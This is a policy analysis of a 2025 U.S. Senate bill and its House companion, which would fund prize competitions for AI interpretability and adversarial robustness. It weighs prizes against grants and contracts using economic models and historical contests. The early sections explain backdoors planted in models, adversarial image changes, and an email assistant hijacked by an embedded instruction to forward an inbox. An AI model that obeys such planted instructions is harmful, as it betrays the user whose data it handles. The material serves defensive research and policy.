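# Government prize competitions for AI interpretability and adversarial robustness

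## What the competitions would reward, and what Congress has proposed

In a prize competition, a sponsor publishes a goal and a set of rules, and pays whoever meets them. Unlike the sponsor of a grant or contract, it does not choose the researchers in advance, and it pays only for results. In 1714, for example, the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding longitude at sea, and both astronomers and clockmakers could compete. Some members of the United States Congress now propose prizes for research into how AI models reach their outputs (interpretability) and for models that keep working properly under deliberate attack (adversarial robustness).

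A prize of this sort offers money for a future result, whereas the Nobel Prizes honour finished work, sometimes decades later, when its effects are clear. The sponsor has to define success beforehand, in terms that a stranger could check, and with a poor definition she may owe the money to an entry that solves nothing. Honouring past work suits a field in which experts can recognise a good result but cannot describe it in advance. Parts of interpretability may well be like that, but the proposal in Congress is to offer prizes for future results.

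A competition's purse is its total prize money, excluding the cost of running it (staff, computing, judges). Some sponsors reserve part of the purse for stage awards, which go to entrants who pass an intermediate round, so that small teams can afford to continue.

### Looking inside a model, and attacking it

Suppose an airport uses an AI model to examine X-ray scans of luggage and flag bags that may hold a knife. The model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic. Its constants, called weights, come from training on many example scans, and no programmer wrote a rule about knives. The guard sees "flag" or "pass" but has no way to tell from that why the model chose it.

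A researcher records the network's internal activity over thousands of scans and finds a feature, or recurring pattern, that appears whenever a scan contains a long, thin, dense shape. When she suppresses the feature, the model stops flagging knives, and when she forces it on, the model flags a bag of socks. Her explanation now rests on intervention as well as correlation, and the airport may learn something useful from it, for instance that the feature also responds to umbrella ribs and ignores ceramic blades. Interpretability is the degree to which people can accurately understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, and the word also refers to research that aims at this understanding. FAS, in *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, compares it to an MRI scan, a picture of internal processes that an observer can follow. The comparison fits the field's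 aim better than its current state, because interpretability researchers seldom have an equivalent of the surgeon's findings against which a radiologist can check a scan.

Contest organisers can supply the missing check by building a fact into the model themselves. Suppose they train the luggage model on doctored scans so that it passes any bag containing a small cross of wire, even if the bag also holds a knife. A hidden behaviour like this, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is called a trojan, or backdoor. The model works normally on ordinary bags, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the trojan. A smuggler with access to the training data would plant one to get knives through. Organisers can use the same method to create planted ground truth, which is a fact about the model that they know because they put it there, and that they can use to mark entries right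 or wrong.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model behaves when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. An attacker might change the brightness of many points in a bag's scan by amounts too small for a guard to notice, causing the model to pass a bag it would otherwise flag. Attacks on language models are usually text. For example, an assistant that sorts an agency's email might open a message with an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and follow it.

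The difficulty of these attacks depends on the attacker. A model that resists someone who can only put objects into a suitcase may still be fooled by someone who can edit the scanner's image files. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and can do. Access to the model is a large part of this. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's weights and internal activity and calculate which pixels to change, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. The distinction also matters to interpretability researchers, because most of their methods require access to the model's internals.

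Red-teaming is a structured attempt to find a system's faults by acting as an attacker. It is most informative when the attackers know what defence is in place and design attacks against it. Attacks designed this way are called adaptive, and they can defeat a defence that stops every attack its builders thought of.

The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, which depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Suppose a team tries to get a model to answer 100 forbidden requests, makes ten attempts at each, and succeeds in 50 of the 1,000 attempts. The rate is 5% if each attempt counts as an attack, but 40% if each request does and the successes fall on 40 different requests. Both figures are correct, so the rulebook has to specify one of them before the contest starts. It should also provide for a hidden test set that entrants never see and that decides the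 final ranking, since entrants who know the test cases can fit their entries to them.

### The Reliable AI Research Act, clause by clause

On 3 December 2025, Senators Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire) and Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana) introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336). The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to run at least one prize competition on interpretability and at least one on adversarial robustness. Both would fall under the prize section of the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act of 1980, the general statute for federal prizes.

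The bill's opening definitions describe interpretability as the degree to which humans can "accurately understand" how a model makes decisions and considers inputs, and how its outputs or behaviours respond to a change in the inputs. This is broader than the MRI comparison suggests, because a study could meet the definition with black-box access alone, by varying the inputs and observing how the outputs change. The word "accurately" excludes explanations that are satisfying but false, but the definition gives judges no method for identifying them.

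The bill defines adversarial robustness as the degree to which a model can resist attacks that would induce "incorrect, restricted, or harmful outputs, while maintaining integrity, reliability, and privacy". The luggage scanner that passes a knife produces an incorrect output. A chatbot that a user talks into giving instructions its developer has forbidden produces a restricted one. The closing condition matters because a model can resist attacks by being useless. A scanner that flags every bag will never let a knife through, but on the most natural reading it fails the "reliability" requirement. The bill also defines red-teaming, much as above, and then uses the word once, for a possible phase of the robustness competition.

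The two competitions have parallel clauses with differences that an organiser would notice quickly.

| | Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advance the science in a manner relevant to commercially available or widely used AI products | Develop capable models designed to be robust in the circumstances of at least one high-impact, high-risk application in government or industry |
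| Optional phases | Frameworks; interpretable models; "unique basic research" | Frameworks; models; red-teaming |
| What the Secretary must consider when writing the criteria | Broadly applicable principles; practical value in high-risk, high-value uses; likelihood of creating standards in government or industry | Broadly applicable principles; practical value in reducing the risk of attack in high-risk, high-value uses |

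The interpretability competition is for scientific work, so a paper could win it, while the robustness competition is for capable, working models. The organisers of the robustness competition would first have to pick an application, since the bill's closest equivalent to a threat model is the phrase "circumstances necessary for" an application. The bill neither defines "high-risk" nor lists applications that qualify, but baggage screening presumably would, and fraud detection at a bank or the control of a power grid might. Phases are optional in both competitions, and the Secretary may open them to the same contestants or to different ones, so one group could build models and another attack them. A phase for "unique basic research" comes close to honouring past work, because judges would probably compare finished studies rather than test entries against a target.

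None of the considerations in the last row is a measure, and they can conflict. A finding about the way many different networks store information may be broadly applicable but have no practical use for years, while a patch that protects one model of scanner may be useful right away but narrow. The bill doesn't assign weights to the considerations. For the one about standards, judges would have to guess whether an agency or an industry body will one day adopt the work.

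The Secretary must "commence carrying out" both competitions within 270 days of enactment, and no clause fixes an end date. Before and during the competitions, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce, the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Cyber Director, the Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), and any expert from the American AI industry whom the Secretary considers relevant. For the robustness competition, the Secretary must also consult the heads of federal agencies with authority or expertise in a suitable application. Neither list includes universities or independent laboratories, where many likely entrants and judges work. The Secretary may delegate the design and administration to a company, a non-profit, or a state, territorial, local or Tribal agency.

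The bill leaves open most of what decides whether a contest works. It does not set the prize money, the number of prizes, or a metric, and it has no rules on who judges or how, though the general prize statute fills some of that gap. It also has no provision on access to models, which may be the hardest of these problems. The interpretability competition has to be relevant to products in commercial or wide use, and the companies behind many of those products give outsiders only black-box access. The bill does not require developers to share weights with contestants. The Secretary could negotiate with the companies or build the competition on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Widely used open-weight models would seem to meet the relevance requirement, but entrants would have to make a scientific case that findings about them carry over to closed products.

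The bill requires only one report on the competitions. Within 180 days of the end of "the first prize competition", the Secretary must tell the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs and the House Committee on Homeland Security how the results inform the two fields, which gaps the competitions exposed, and what Congress should do next. If one competition ran a year longer than the other, the report would be due before the longer competition ended.

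The last section authorises $10 million for fiscal years 2026 through 2030. Spread evenly, that is $2 million a year for two competitions, including running costs as well as prizes. A team that had to train a large model from scratch could spend more than the whole authorisation, so the robustness money would more plausibly go to people who harden existing models or build small ones for a narrow task. The bill as introduced also does not quite fund the competitions, because it authorises the money to carry out "this section", which contains only the authorisation. The drafters surely meant "this Act", and a committee could easily correct the wording.

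### The sponsors' case

Senator Hassan presents the bill as a security measure in her office's press release, *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*. She describes research that makes AI "harder to manipulate and easier to predict" and connects it to defence against foreign adversaries, including China. In the same release, Senator Banks speaks of giving American workers every advantage and of understanding how the labour market is changing. He does not mention interpretability or robustness.

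August Pfluger, a Republican from Texas, announced a companion bill in the House of Representatives on 30 September 2026. According to San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026), he argues that AI is spreading through the economy and national defence while adversaries are already looking for ways to manipulate it. His account of the bill matches the Senate text on the main points: two competitions, led by the Department of Homeland Security, with $10 million over five years.

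Both offices claim that the bill would provide "some of the first significant federal funding" for foundational AI security science. This somewhat overstates how new the funding would be, since the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened programmes on explainable AI and on defences against deceptive inputs in the late 2010s. The claim is more accurate if it refers only to civilian departments.

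Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies on AI policy, also supports Pfluger. In the statement published by San Angelo LIVE!, ARI's president, Brad Carson, argues that models are going into some of the country's most vulnerable systems before anyone fully understands how they reach decisions, and that an incident in one of them could spread through federal agencies. His remedy is to invest in new talent to broaden the field of assurance and interpretability research. ARI's *Our Priorities* also recommends funding research in interpretability, robustness, safety and security, but does not specify a funding method.

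These are good reasons to want the research, but they do not yet justify using prizes to get it. Carson's point about talent might even count against prizes, which pay people only after they have a result and give newcomers nothing to live on until then. Supporters of a rival bill, the AI Grand Challenges Act, did defend the use of prizes. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* quotes them calling such challenges "cost-effective" and able to draw in people from many disciplines.

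### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Senate referred S. 3336 to its Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on the day it was introduced, and the bill seems to have stayed there. The American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, lists one co-sponsor and shows the introduction as the only action. PolicySoup's tracking page of the same title also places the bill in committee, with no hearing or amendment on record. No news of movement on the bill or Pfluger's companion had surfaced by early December.

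Bills with stronger backing also stalled. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

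Any bill that has not passed by the end of the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under a new number and start over in committee. Democrats take control of both chambers that day, according to The Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). The Future of AI Innovation Act, which also contains prize competitions, won a voice vote in a Senate committee in 2024 but had to start over in the next Congress. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that four senators reintroduced it in February 2026.

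A small bill can still pass in December as part of a larger one, usually the annual defence bill. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the AI provisions that members were trying to attach to the defence bill concerned exports of advanced chips. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a forecast by the law firm Crowell & Moring, also identifies chip exports as the subject on which the outgoing Congress may act. Reintroduction in 2027 looks more likely than passage in December. Hassan, whose Senate term runs to January 2029, would then sponsor the bill as a member of the majority.

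Passing the bill would not by itself give the Secretary money to spend. An authorisation, such as the $10 million in S. 3336, sets up a programme and states how much Congress may later provide for it. An appropriation is the separate law that lets a department spend, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised, or nothing. Fiscal year 2026, the first of the five that the bill covers, ended on the day of Pfluger's announcement. Senate appropriators did not release their Homeland Security proposal for fiscal 2027 until 12 November, six weeks into that year, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If Congress enacted the bill but appropriated nothing, the Secretary would have 270 days to start two competitions without any new money.

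## Choosing between a prize, a grant and a contract

If Congress did provide the money, the Department of Homeland Security could offer a prize, give grants to researchers with promising proposals, or contract with a firm to do a specified job. These options differ most when the research fails.

Suppose the department wants a way to detect trojans in baggage scanners. Under a grant, a university team proposes a method, the department pays salaries and computing bills as they come in, and the team doesn't have to repay the money if the method doesn't work. Under a contract, the department picks a firm, agrees with it on the work, and pays at milestones or on delivery. Under a prize, the department publishes a test and pays only the teams that pass it.

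| | Grant | Contract | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for failure | The sponsor | The sponsor or the firm, depending on the terms | The entrants |
| Who chooses the method | The researcher, once the sponsor has approved the proposal | Mostly the sponsor | Each entrant |
| When the money arrives | In advance, or as costs arise | At milestones or on delivery | After success, apart from any stage awards |
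| Who takes part | Researchers the sponsor selects | A firm the sponsor selects | Anyone eligible |

Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, explain that researchers seldom take grant money and do nothing, because they expect to apply again and the sponsor will remember what they did last time. On their account, a grant works much like a prize, except that the researcher must persuade the sponsor beforehand that the result will deserve one. A good reputation is often enough to do that, so an unknown researcher with a good idea is at a disadvantage, which is one of the better reasons to try a prize.

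CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers it an advantage that prizes shift risk to entrants, because an agency that pays only for success can afford to set ambitious goals. But entrants will want compensation for that risk. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) gives the example of drug development, in which fewer than one effort in five produces a drug, so a reward paid only for successes must be at least five times the average cost of an effort. If a project on trojan detection costs $300,000 and has a one in five chance of success, the prize would have to be at least $1.5 million to make entering worthwhile for anyone motivated by money. That is three-quarters of what S. 3336 would authorise in an average year, and it would cover only one target in one of the two competitions.

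### Wright's comparison, with numbers

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), the economist Brian Wright used a formal model to compare patents, prizes and research contracts. Gallini and Scotchmer credit him with the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on what researchers know and the sponsor doesn't. If the sponsor knew the cost and value of every project, it could choose the best ones and pay for them on delivery with tax money. A patent would do worse because its holder earns the reward by charging a high price, so some people who would have used the invention at a lower price go without.

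Patents matter little for interpretability. Maurer and Scotchmer observe that even if someone could patent the knowledge that DNA is a double helix, it would be hard to collect a royalty for each use. The same is true of a finding about how neural networks store information. That leaves the prize and the contract, and a simplified example shows how they differ.

Suppose that a working trojan detector is worth B = $5 million to the public, that an attempt costs c = $500,000, and that each team has an independent chance p = 30% of success. With n teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n. The sponsor should add teams as long as the increase in P(n) from the next one, multiplied by B, is at least c. The fourth team raises the chance from 66% to 76%, which is worth just over $500,000. The fifth adds seven percentage points, worth about $360,000, so the sponsor should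 stop at four.

With a contract, the government can hire just four teams, whereas a prize lets each team decide whether to enter based only on whether its expected winnings cover its costs. If every entrant is equally likely to win a prize of size W, teams enter as long as P(n) × W / n is at least c, where P(n) is the chance of success with n teams and c is each team's cost. A prize equal to the full public value of $5 million attracts nine teams, since each can expect about $533,000 against a cost of $500,000. The five extra teams spend a total of $2.5 million to raise the chance of success from 76% to 96%, a gain worth $1 million.

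The sponsor can prevent this waste by offering less. A prize of $2.8 million attracts exactly four teams and costs the sponsor $2.1 million on average, compared with $2 million for four contracts. A prize therefore has no advantage over a contract when the sponsor knows all the numbers, so any advantage has to come from something the researchers know and the sponsor doesn't.

Suppose the teams know that each available method has only a 5% chance of working, while the sponsor still believes the chance is 30%. Four contracts cost $2 million and give a 19% chance of a detector, which is worth $930,000. The $2.8 million prize attracts nobody, because even a lone entrant would spend $500,000 for expected winnings of $140,000, so the sponsor loses only the cost of organising the contest. The sponsor can also underestimate the chance. If it is really 60%, two teams would be enough, but the prize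 attracts five and the contracts pay for four. A prize is therefore better at keeping a sponsor from paying for bad projects than at preventing more good projects than society needs.

Like the models it imitates, the example has the weakness of treating all teams as alike. Maurer and Scotchmer object that such models, including Wright's, assume everyone knows how spending turns into knowledge, and so leave out the case in which only one person has had the idea. They also point out that a prize gives the sponsor no control over who enters. If one firm could do the work for $60 and another for $70, a $100 prize would cover the costs of only one of them, and the firm that enters may be the more expensive one.

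### When a prize is the better choice

Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot (2011), in *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement*, sort the instruments by what the sponsor knows. A sponsor that knows both what it needs and how to make it can use ordinary procurement. A prize suits a sponsor that can specify the need but not the technology. A sponsor that can specify neither cannot write the rules for a prize. Combined with Wright's problem, this gives four conditions for preferring a prize to a grant or a contract. Someone must be able to verify success, the sponsor must not know who can solve the problem, many people must be able to try, and they must be able to fund their own work until the competition ends.

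Verification here means that a court could confirm the result, which Maurer and Scotchmer distinguish from an outsider being able to observe it. If no court could tell whether an entrant met the standard, the sponsor can refuse to pay, and entrants who foresee this will not compete. John Harrison, who built the clock that solved the longitude problem, waited until 1773 for part of his money after a bitter dispute over the conditions. A clear standard can also hurt entrants. A $30 million prize announced in 1992 for an efficient refrigerator required the winner to sell 250,000 of them by 1997. Whirlpool won the contest but received nothing because it sold only 200,000.

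The sponsor can avoid the problem by promising to pay whoever does best, with no minimum standard. Air races between the world wars used this rule, which is sensible for a race. The rule guarantees that someone wins the money, but the winning entry may be of little use.

CSET describes a small contest that met all four conditions. In 2020 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's purchasing, wanted software that would read licence agreements and flag terms unfavourable to the government. Contracting officers already knew what such terms looked like, many programmers could attempt the task, and an attempt was cheap. The agency offered $20,000 in total prize money and got three solutions it could license.

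#### Interpretability

Verifying entries is the obvious difficulty. Organisers can plant faults in a model and check whether entrants find them, but the bill aims at more than finding planted faults. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a 2026 guide for university teams that want to join a new research programme, warns that automatic explanations may be fluent but unfaithful to what the model does. A prize with loose terms would attract such explanations, because they are easy to produce and pleasant to read.

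The government may already know who could do the work. Much of the published research comes from a few large AI companies, some university groups and a handful of non-profits, and a competent programme officer could quickly list most of them. A prize makes more sense for reaching students and independent researchers, whom the officer would probably miss. Many of them could enter if the contest uses small open-weight models. If the goal concerns the largest commercial models, few people could enter beyond those to whom the developers give access.

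Paying for the work up front is a bigger problem for entrants in interpretability than in most prize subjects. A company that builds a better refrigerator can sell it even if it loses, but a losing interpretability team is left with perhaps a paper, after a year of salaries that someone else had to pay. Stage awards would help, but a sponsor that gives most teams enough to live on is more or less making grants.

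#### Adversarial robustness

A successful attack is easy to verify because anyone can repeat it, for example by submitting the same altered scan and checking that the scanner misses the knife. Verifying a defence is harder, because the defence is supposed to stop every attack within the threat model and the organisers can only report that the attacks they tried failed. DARPA lists credible measurement of robustness among its unsolved research problems, so a government contest would have to rely on measures that another part of the government considers inadequate.

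Attackers meet the other conditions well. Nobody knows in advance who will find the trick that beats a particular chatbot, thousands of people could try with black-box access, and an attempt may take an evening. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a similar prize from cryptography. RSA, a company whose encryption depended on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, offered $250,000 to anyone who could factor a particular 2,048-bit number. The company was better off if nobody claimed the money, because an unclaimed prize gave it more confidence in its product. That confidence is justified only if capable people tried hard to win, though. An unclaimed prize for breaking a scanner might mean that the scanner is robust, or that competent attackers spent their time on other things.

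Defenders need models, data and computing, and the bill calls for "capable" models suited to a particular high-risk use, which few amateurs could supply. Companies could, and unlike interpretability researchers, they would have something to sell afterwards. But a company with a very good defence may prefer to keep it rather than enter it for a prize. John Hyatt invented celluloid while pursuing a billiard-ball maker's prize for an ivory substitute, but patented it instead because it had so many other uses.

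The sponsor can make entry more attractive by following the prize with a contract. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2017) analyses a sponsor that wants a new idea and then needs someone to carry it out cheaply, who may not be the innovator. In the model, the sponsor should favour the innovator for the follow-on contract if the idea is valuable enough, and handicap the innovator otherwise. A team that hardens a baggage scanner against attack could compete for the contract to install the defence. A discovery about neural networks has no obvious follow-on contract, because it doesn't need to be installed.

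So a prize for attacks is easy to justify, while the case for a defence prize depends on the test and on what the winner can sell. A prize for interpretability in general looks hard to justify unless the organisers narrow the goal to something they can check. Historical evidence suggests that people enter prizes for reasons other than the money, so supporters of the bill may reply that prizes are more useful than theory implies.

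### What earlier prizes achieved

The best evidence comes from farm machinery. From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave money and medals for ploughs, reapers, steam engines and other machines at an annual show. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches a century of the Society's records, covering 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, to British patents. The Society published its list of prizes a year ahead, so the researchers could test whether a larger prize offer for one type of machine was followed by more entries and patents of that type.

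Doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and each additional medal with 12% more. The number of cash prizes seems to have mattered more than their size. Doubling the number of prizes while keeping their average value the same was associated with 23% more entrants, while raising the average value without adding prizes was associated with slightly fewer.

More entries don't show that a prize caused any invention. The Society may have offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving, in which case patents would have risen anyway. Brunt and colleagues address this problem by using a rotation that the Society adopted for administrative reasons. By the mid-1850s there were too many entries to test, so the Society divided the machines into three groups and made each group eligible every third year. This schedule determined which machines were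 eligible between 1856 and 1872, and invention is unlikely to have followed the same three-year cycle by chance. The Society may still have had some control over how much to offer within a group, so the arrangement is not quite an experiment, but it is much closer to one than most evidence on prizes.

In the rotation years, each additional medal was associated with 8% more patents in the same category, and each additional gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. Among patents whose owners paid a £50 renewal fee, the estimated effect of a medal rises to 18%, but this estimate does not hold up well once money prizes are included. The analysis finds no effect distinguishable from zero over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880. The study's explanation is that the rotation years give the cleanest comparison. A sceptic could answer that the effect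 appears in only one of the three periods, and that the gold-medal figures rest on just 16 medals announced by the Society in the entire record.

Brunt and colleagues also checked whether prizes merely moved inventors from one type of machine to another, with no overall gain. Among people who entered or patented repeatedly, they found no significant tendency to switch to the machines that carried a prize that year. They could not rule out that some inventors held back a finished machine until a prize was offered for it, which would inflate the estimates.

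This history is awkward for S. 3336 because people entered for the medal more than the cash. The average cash prize was worth about a third of the sale price of one winning machine, and in 1848 the manufacturers complained that even the winners didn't recover their expenses. The medal mattered because a farmer choosing between two reapers would buy the one with the Society's approval. A firm that sells AI security could use a government medal the same way. Interpretability has few buyers to impress, although a medal might help a young researcher get a job.

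The Society also tested entries carefully. Engineers tried reapers on working farms at harvest and measured the force needed to pull ploughs with an instrument built for the purpose. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because none of the entries was good enough, and a year later they gave it to an improved version of one of the rejected machines. Trials cost about £2,000 a year in the 1870s, which was a major reason the Society later held fewer of them.

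In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents* (2013), Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas studied the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851, where juries gave medals to finished work. They found that patenting later increased in the winning technologies, which they attribute to publicity. Juries pick promising technologies, so patenting in some of them might have increased without a medal. Comparing them with technologies that didn't win reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The result is more relevant to a prize for "unique basic research", which would also reward finished work, than to one with a fixed target.

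Modern prizes are larger, but there is less evidence about them. In 2010 three teams shared the $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize for cars that could travel 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of petrol. For *Grand Innovation Prizes* (2012), Fiona Murray and colleagues observed the contest and interviewed and surveyed participants. They report that writing the specifications was much more complicated than economic theory allows for, that incentives other than the prize money mattered, and that theorists had largely overlooked the work of governing a contest while it runs. The study is useful to organisers, but it can't show whether the cars would have existed without the prize, because it covers one contest with nothing to compare it to.

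Supporters of prizes often cite the earlier Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent over $100 million competing for its $10 million award. Whether that spending was worthwhile depends on what the losing teams learned. In Wright's framework, much of it could be waste, as when nine teams do the work of four. A sponsor that looks only at its own budget will miss this waste because the teams spend their own or their backers' money.

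Zorina Khan, an economic historian, is the best-known sceptic of prizes. Her *Premium Inventions* compares patents and prizes in Britain and the United States from 1750 to 1930. She argues more broadly that prize committees tended to reward standing and connections, whereas patent holders had to satisfy customers. Award records can show that a committee had favourites, but they are weaker evidence of what would have happened under another arrangement, since inventors who sought prizes may have differed from those who relied on patents. Her objection applies fully when a panel judges essays about interpretability, but less when scores on a hidden test set decide the winner.

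None of these studies compares a prize with a grant of the same size for the same problem, which is the comparison Congress would need. CSET's spending totals are a rough substitute. Federal agencies ran 814 prize competitions between 2010 and 2020 and awarded about $243 million, compared with $1.3 trillion of federal research and development spending. The prizes were small, averaging about $300,000 per competition, but the total excludes running costs and entrants' own spending, and the figures don't show what either kind of federal spending achieved. CSET says that prizes can supplement basic and applied research but can't replace it.

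### Money already in the field

Agencies have already funded work in the field, so the sponsors' claim that theirs would be some of the first significant federal money there looks even weaker.

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid about a dozen teams to build models that could explain their outputs, and to test the explanations on users. David Gunning, who started the programme, and colleagues reported in 2021 that explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. A contest that scored explanations on an easy task could therefore have missed a good explanation. DARPA announced a second programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in 2019. Some of its teams built defences, and others built a shared platform for attacking them. The intelligence agencies' research arm funded TrojAI, a programme on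 detecting trojans. The National Science Foundation began making grants for safe machine learning in 2023, partly with philanthropic money.

AI Forge, a programme led by DARPA, is the nearest rival to the bill. The White House's AI Action Plan called for the programme in July 2025, more than four months before Senator Hassan introduced S. 3336. It covers interpretability, adversarial robustness and control (methods for keeping an AI system within its operators' intentions). In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of over fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and used it to draw up the research challenges in the *AI Forge* guide. The guide sets five challenges for each subject, and DARPA plans to revise them every six months. DARPA's partners are the NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. The bill would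 require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult NSF and NIST, both of which are already involved in AI Forge.

In AI Forge, university teams pitch ideas to the government, and the teams it chooses get access to the companies' models and to computing on the scale that the companies use. For interpretability research, that access, which the bill leaves out, may be worth more than cash. But AI Forge is for university-led teams working on national security problems, so a small security firm or a self-taught researcher would have a better chance with a prize.

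Britain also chose grants. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. The project offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing, for research on keeping AI systems under control, including interpretability. The opening fund was about twice what S. 3336 would authorise over five years.

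The claim about first money is no stronger if one counts only prizes. CSET found 27 federal prize competitions on AI or cybersecurity in 2024, with more than $36 million in awards, about eighteen times the bill's yearly average. Most of the money came from the Department of Defense, and most of the contests had nothing to do with interpretability. The sponsors could fairly make the narrower claim that the bill would create one of the first federal prizes dedicated to interpretability, but that doesn't settle whether interpretability suits a prize.

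### Would the companies do it anyway?

A sponsor should also ask what the large AI companies would do without its money. Several employ interpretability teams, and all of them have commercial reasons to stop users from tricking their chatbots. They have the model weights, the computing power and the money for salaries. $2 million a year is trivial relative to their budgets, and if they are allowed to enter, the government could end up paying a company for work the company had already finished.

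DARPA replies that the companies neglect problems with no immediate commercial payoff, which remain "underfunded and under-explored". That claim isn't enough evidence on its own, because DARPA is justifying its own programme and gives no spending figures, but the economic argument behind it is respectable. Gallini and Scotchmer, following Kenneth Arrow, explain that the information in an invention costs its inventor a great deal and its rivals very little, so a company that publishes a discovery has paid for research that benefits everyone. It will tend to do less of that research than the public would want, and to keep more of it private.

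How much a prize adds depends on whether developers already have reason to solve the problem. A developer loses customers if strangers can make its assistant forward their email, so it has good reason to defend against that attack, and a prize for the same defence would add little. It has much less reason to help a bank or an airport diagnose a failure without its cooperation. One of DARPA's interpretability challenges is to do this with only black-box access, by finding out why a system failed after a long series of interactions. The developer already has access to the internals, and it may not want its customers to be able to prove who was at fault for an accident.

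Public money is most likely to pay for something new on problems like this one. Some of them would also suit a prize. Organisers could build a system with a known fault, let it run until it fails, give entrants the record of its inputs and outputs, and check whose diagnosis is right. Universities might develop diagnostic methods under AI Forge and then compete against a consultant or a student who had no grant. The planted fault would need to resemble faults that occur in practice, because otherwise entrants would get good at finding artificial faults rather than real ones.

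## Legal authority, host agency and timetable

A federal agency could run a contest on diagnosing planted faults without waiting for S. 3336 to pass. The general prize statute, 15 U.S.C. 3719, lets the head of any executive agency offer prizes for innovation that could advance the agency's mission. Congress passed it in 2010 and made technical and clarifying changes in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Prize Competitions* (2018). S. 3336 would require Homeland Security to use this power, but most of the procedure would still come from the general statute.

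### From topic to public notice

The agency first chooses a topic relevant to its mission. Airport scanners clearly qualify for Homeland Security, which screens passengers. How commercial chatbots store information is less clearly relevant, but S. 3336 would resolve the question by requiring a contest on interpretability. The agency head must also consult widely on topics, both inside and outside government. This gives the department a reason to consult universities and independent laboratories, which are not on S. 3336's own list of parties to consult.

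The statute allows several kinds of competition. A "point solution" prize pays for the answer to a well-defined problem, such as finding the trojan in a scanner. An "exposition" prize draws attention to a range of ideas and most closely matches the "unique basic research" phase in S. 3336. A participation prize encourages contestants to learn skills or change their behaviour, as a public event for attacking chatbots might. Agencies may also devise other kinds, so the classification is unlikely to rule out a competition design.

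The agency then publishes a notice on a government website such as Challenge.gov, giving the subject, the eligibility rules, how to register, the prize money and the basis for choosing a winner. Organisers of an interpretability prize should worry most about the last of these. The basis need not be a metric, so letting experts pick the most insightful entry would probably be lawful. But the judges have to use the published basis, so they can't simply switch to another if the organisers discover halfway through that fluent but wrong explanations can score well.

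### Who can win the money

An individual must be a citizen or permanent resident of the United States to win cash, whether entering alone or in a group. A private organisation must be incorporated in the United States and keep its primary place of business there. Federal employees cannot win for work they do as part of their jobs.

People on student or temporary work visas can't win cash prizes as individuals, and on a strict reading of the eligibility rule, neither can a group of individuals that includes one. The FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, took the strict reading in one of its contests, reserving the prizes for citizens, permanent residents and teams made up of them, subject to verification. Under that reading, three doctoral students at an American university who registered as individuals could find every fault in a test model and still win no cash because one of them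 was an Indian citizen on a student visa. Such teams are common in computer science, and many engineers at AI companies hold temporary work visas.

The students may do better by entering through their university. A private organisation's eligibility depends on where it is incorporated and does business, and the statute has no rule about the nationality of its staff. A large American AI company could therefore enter with a team in London, while an Oxford group or an independent researcher in Berlin could not win a prize. The rule most disadvantages unattached researchers and informal teams, who are the people a prize is supposed to reach.

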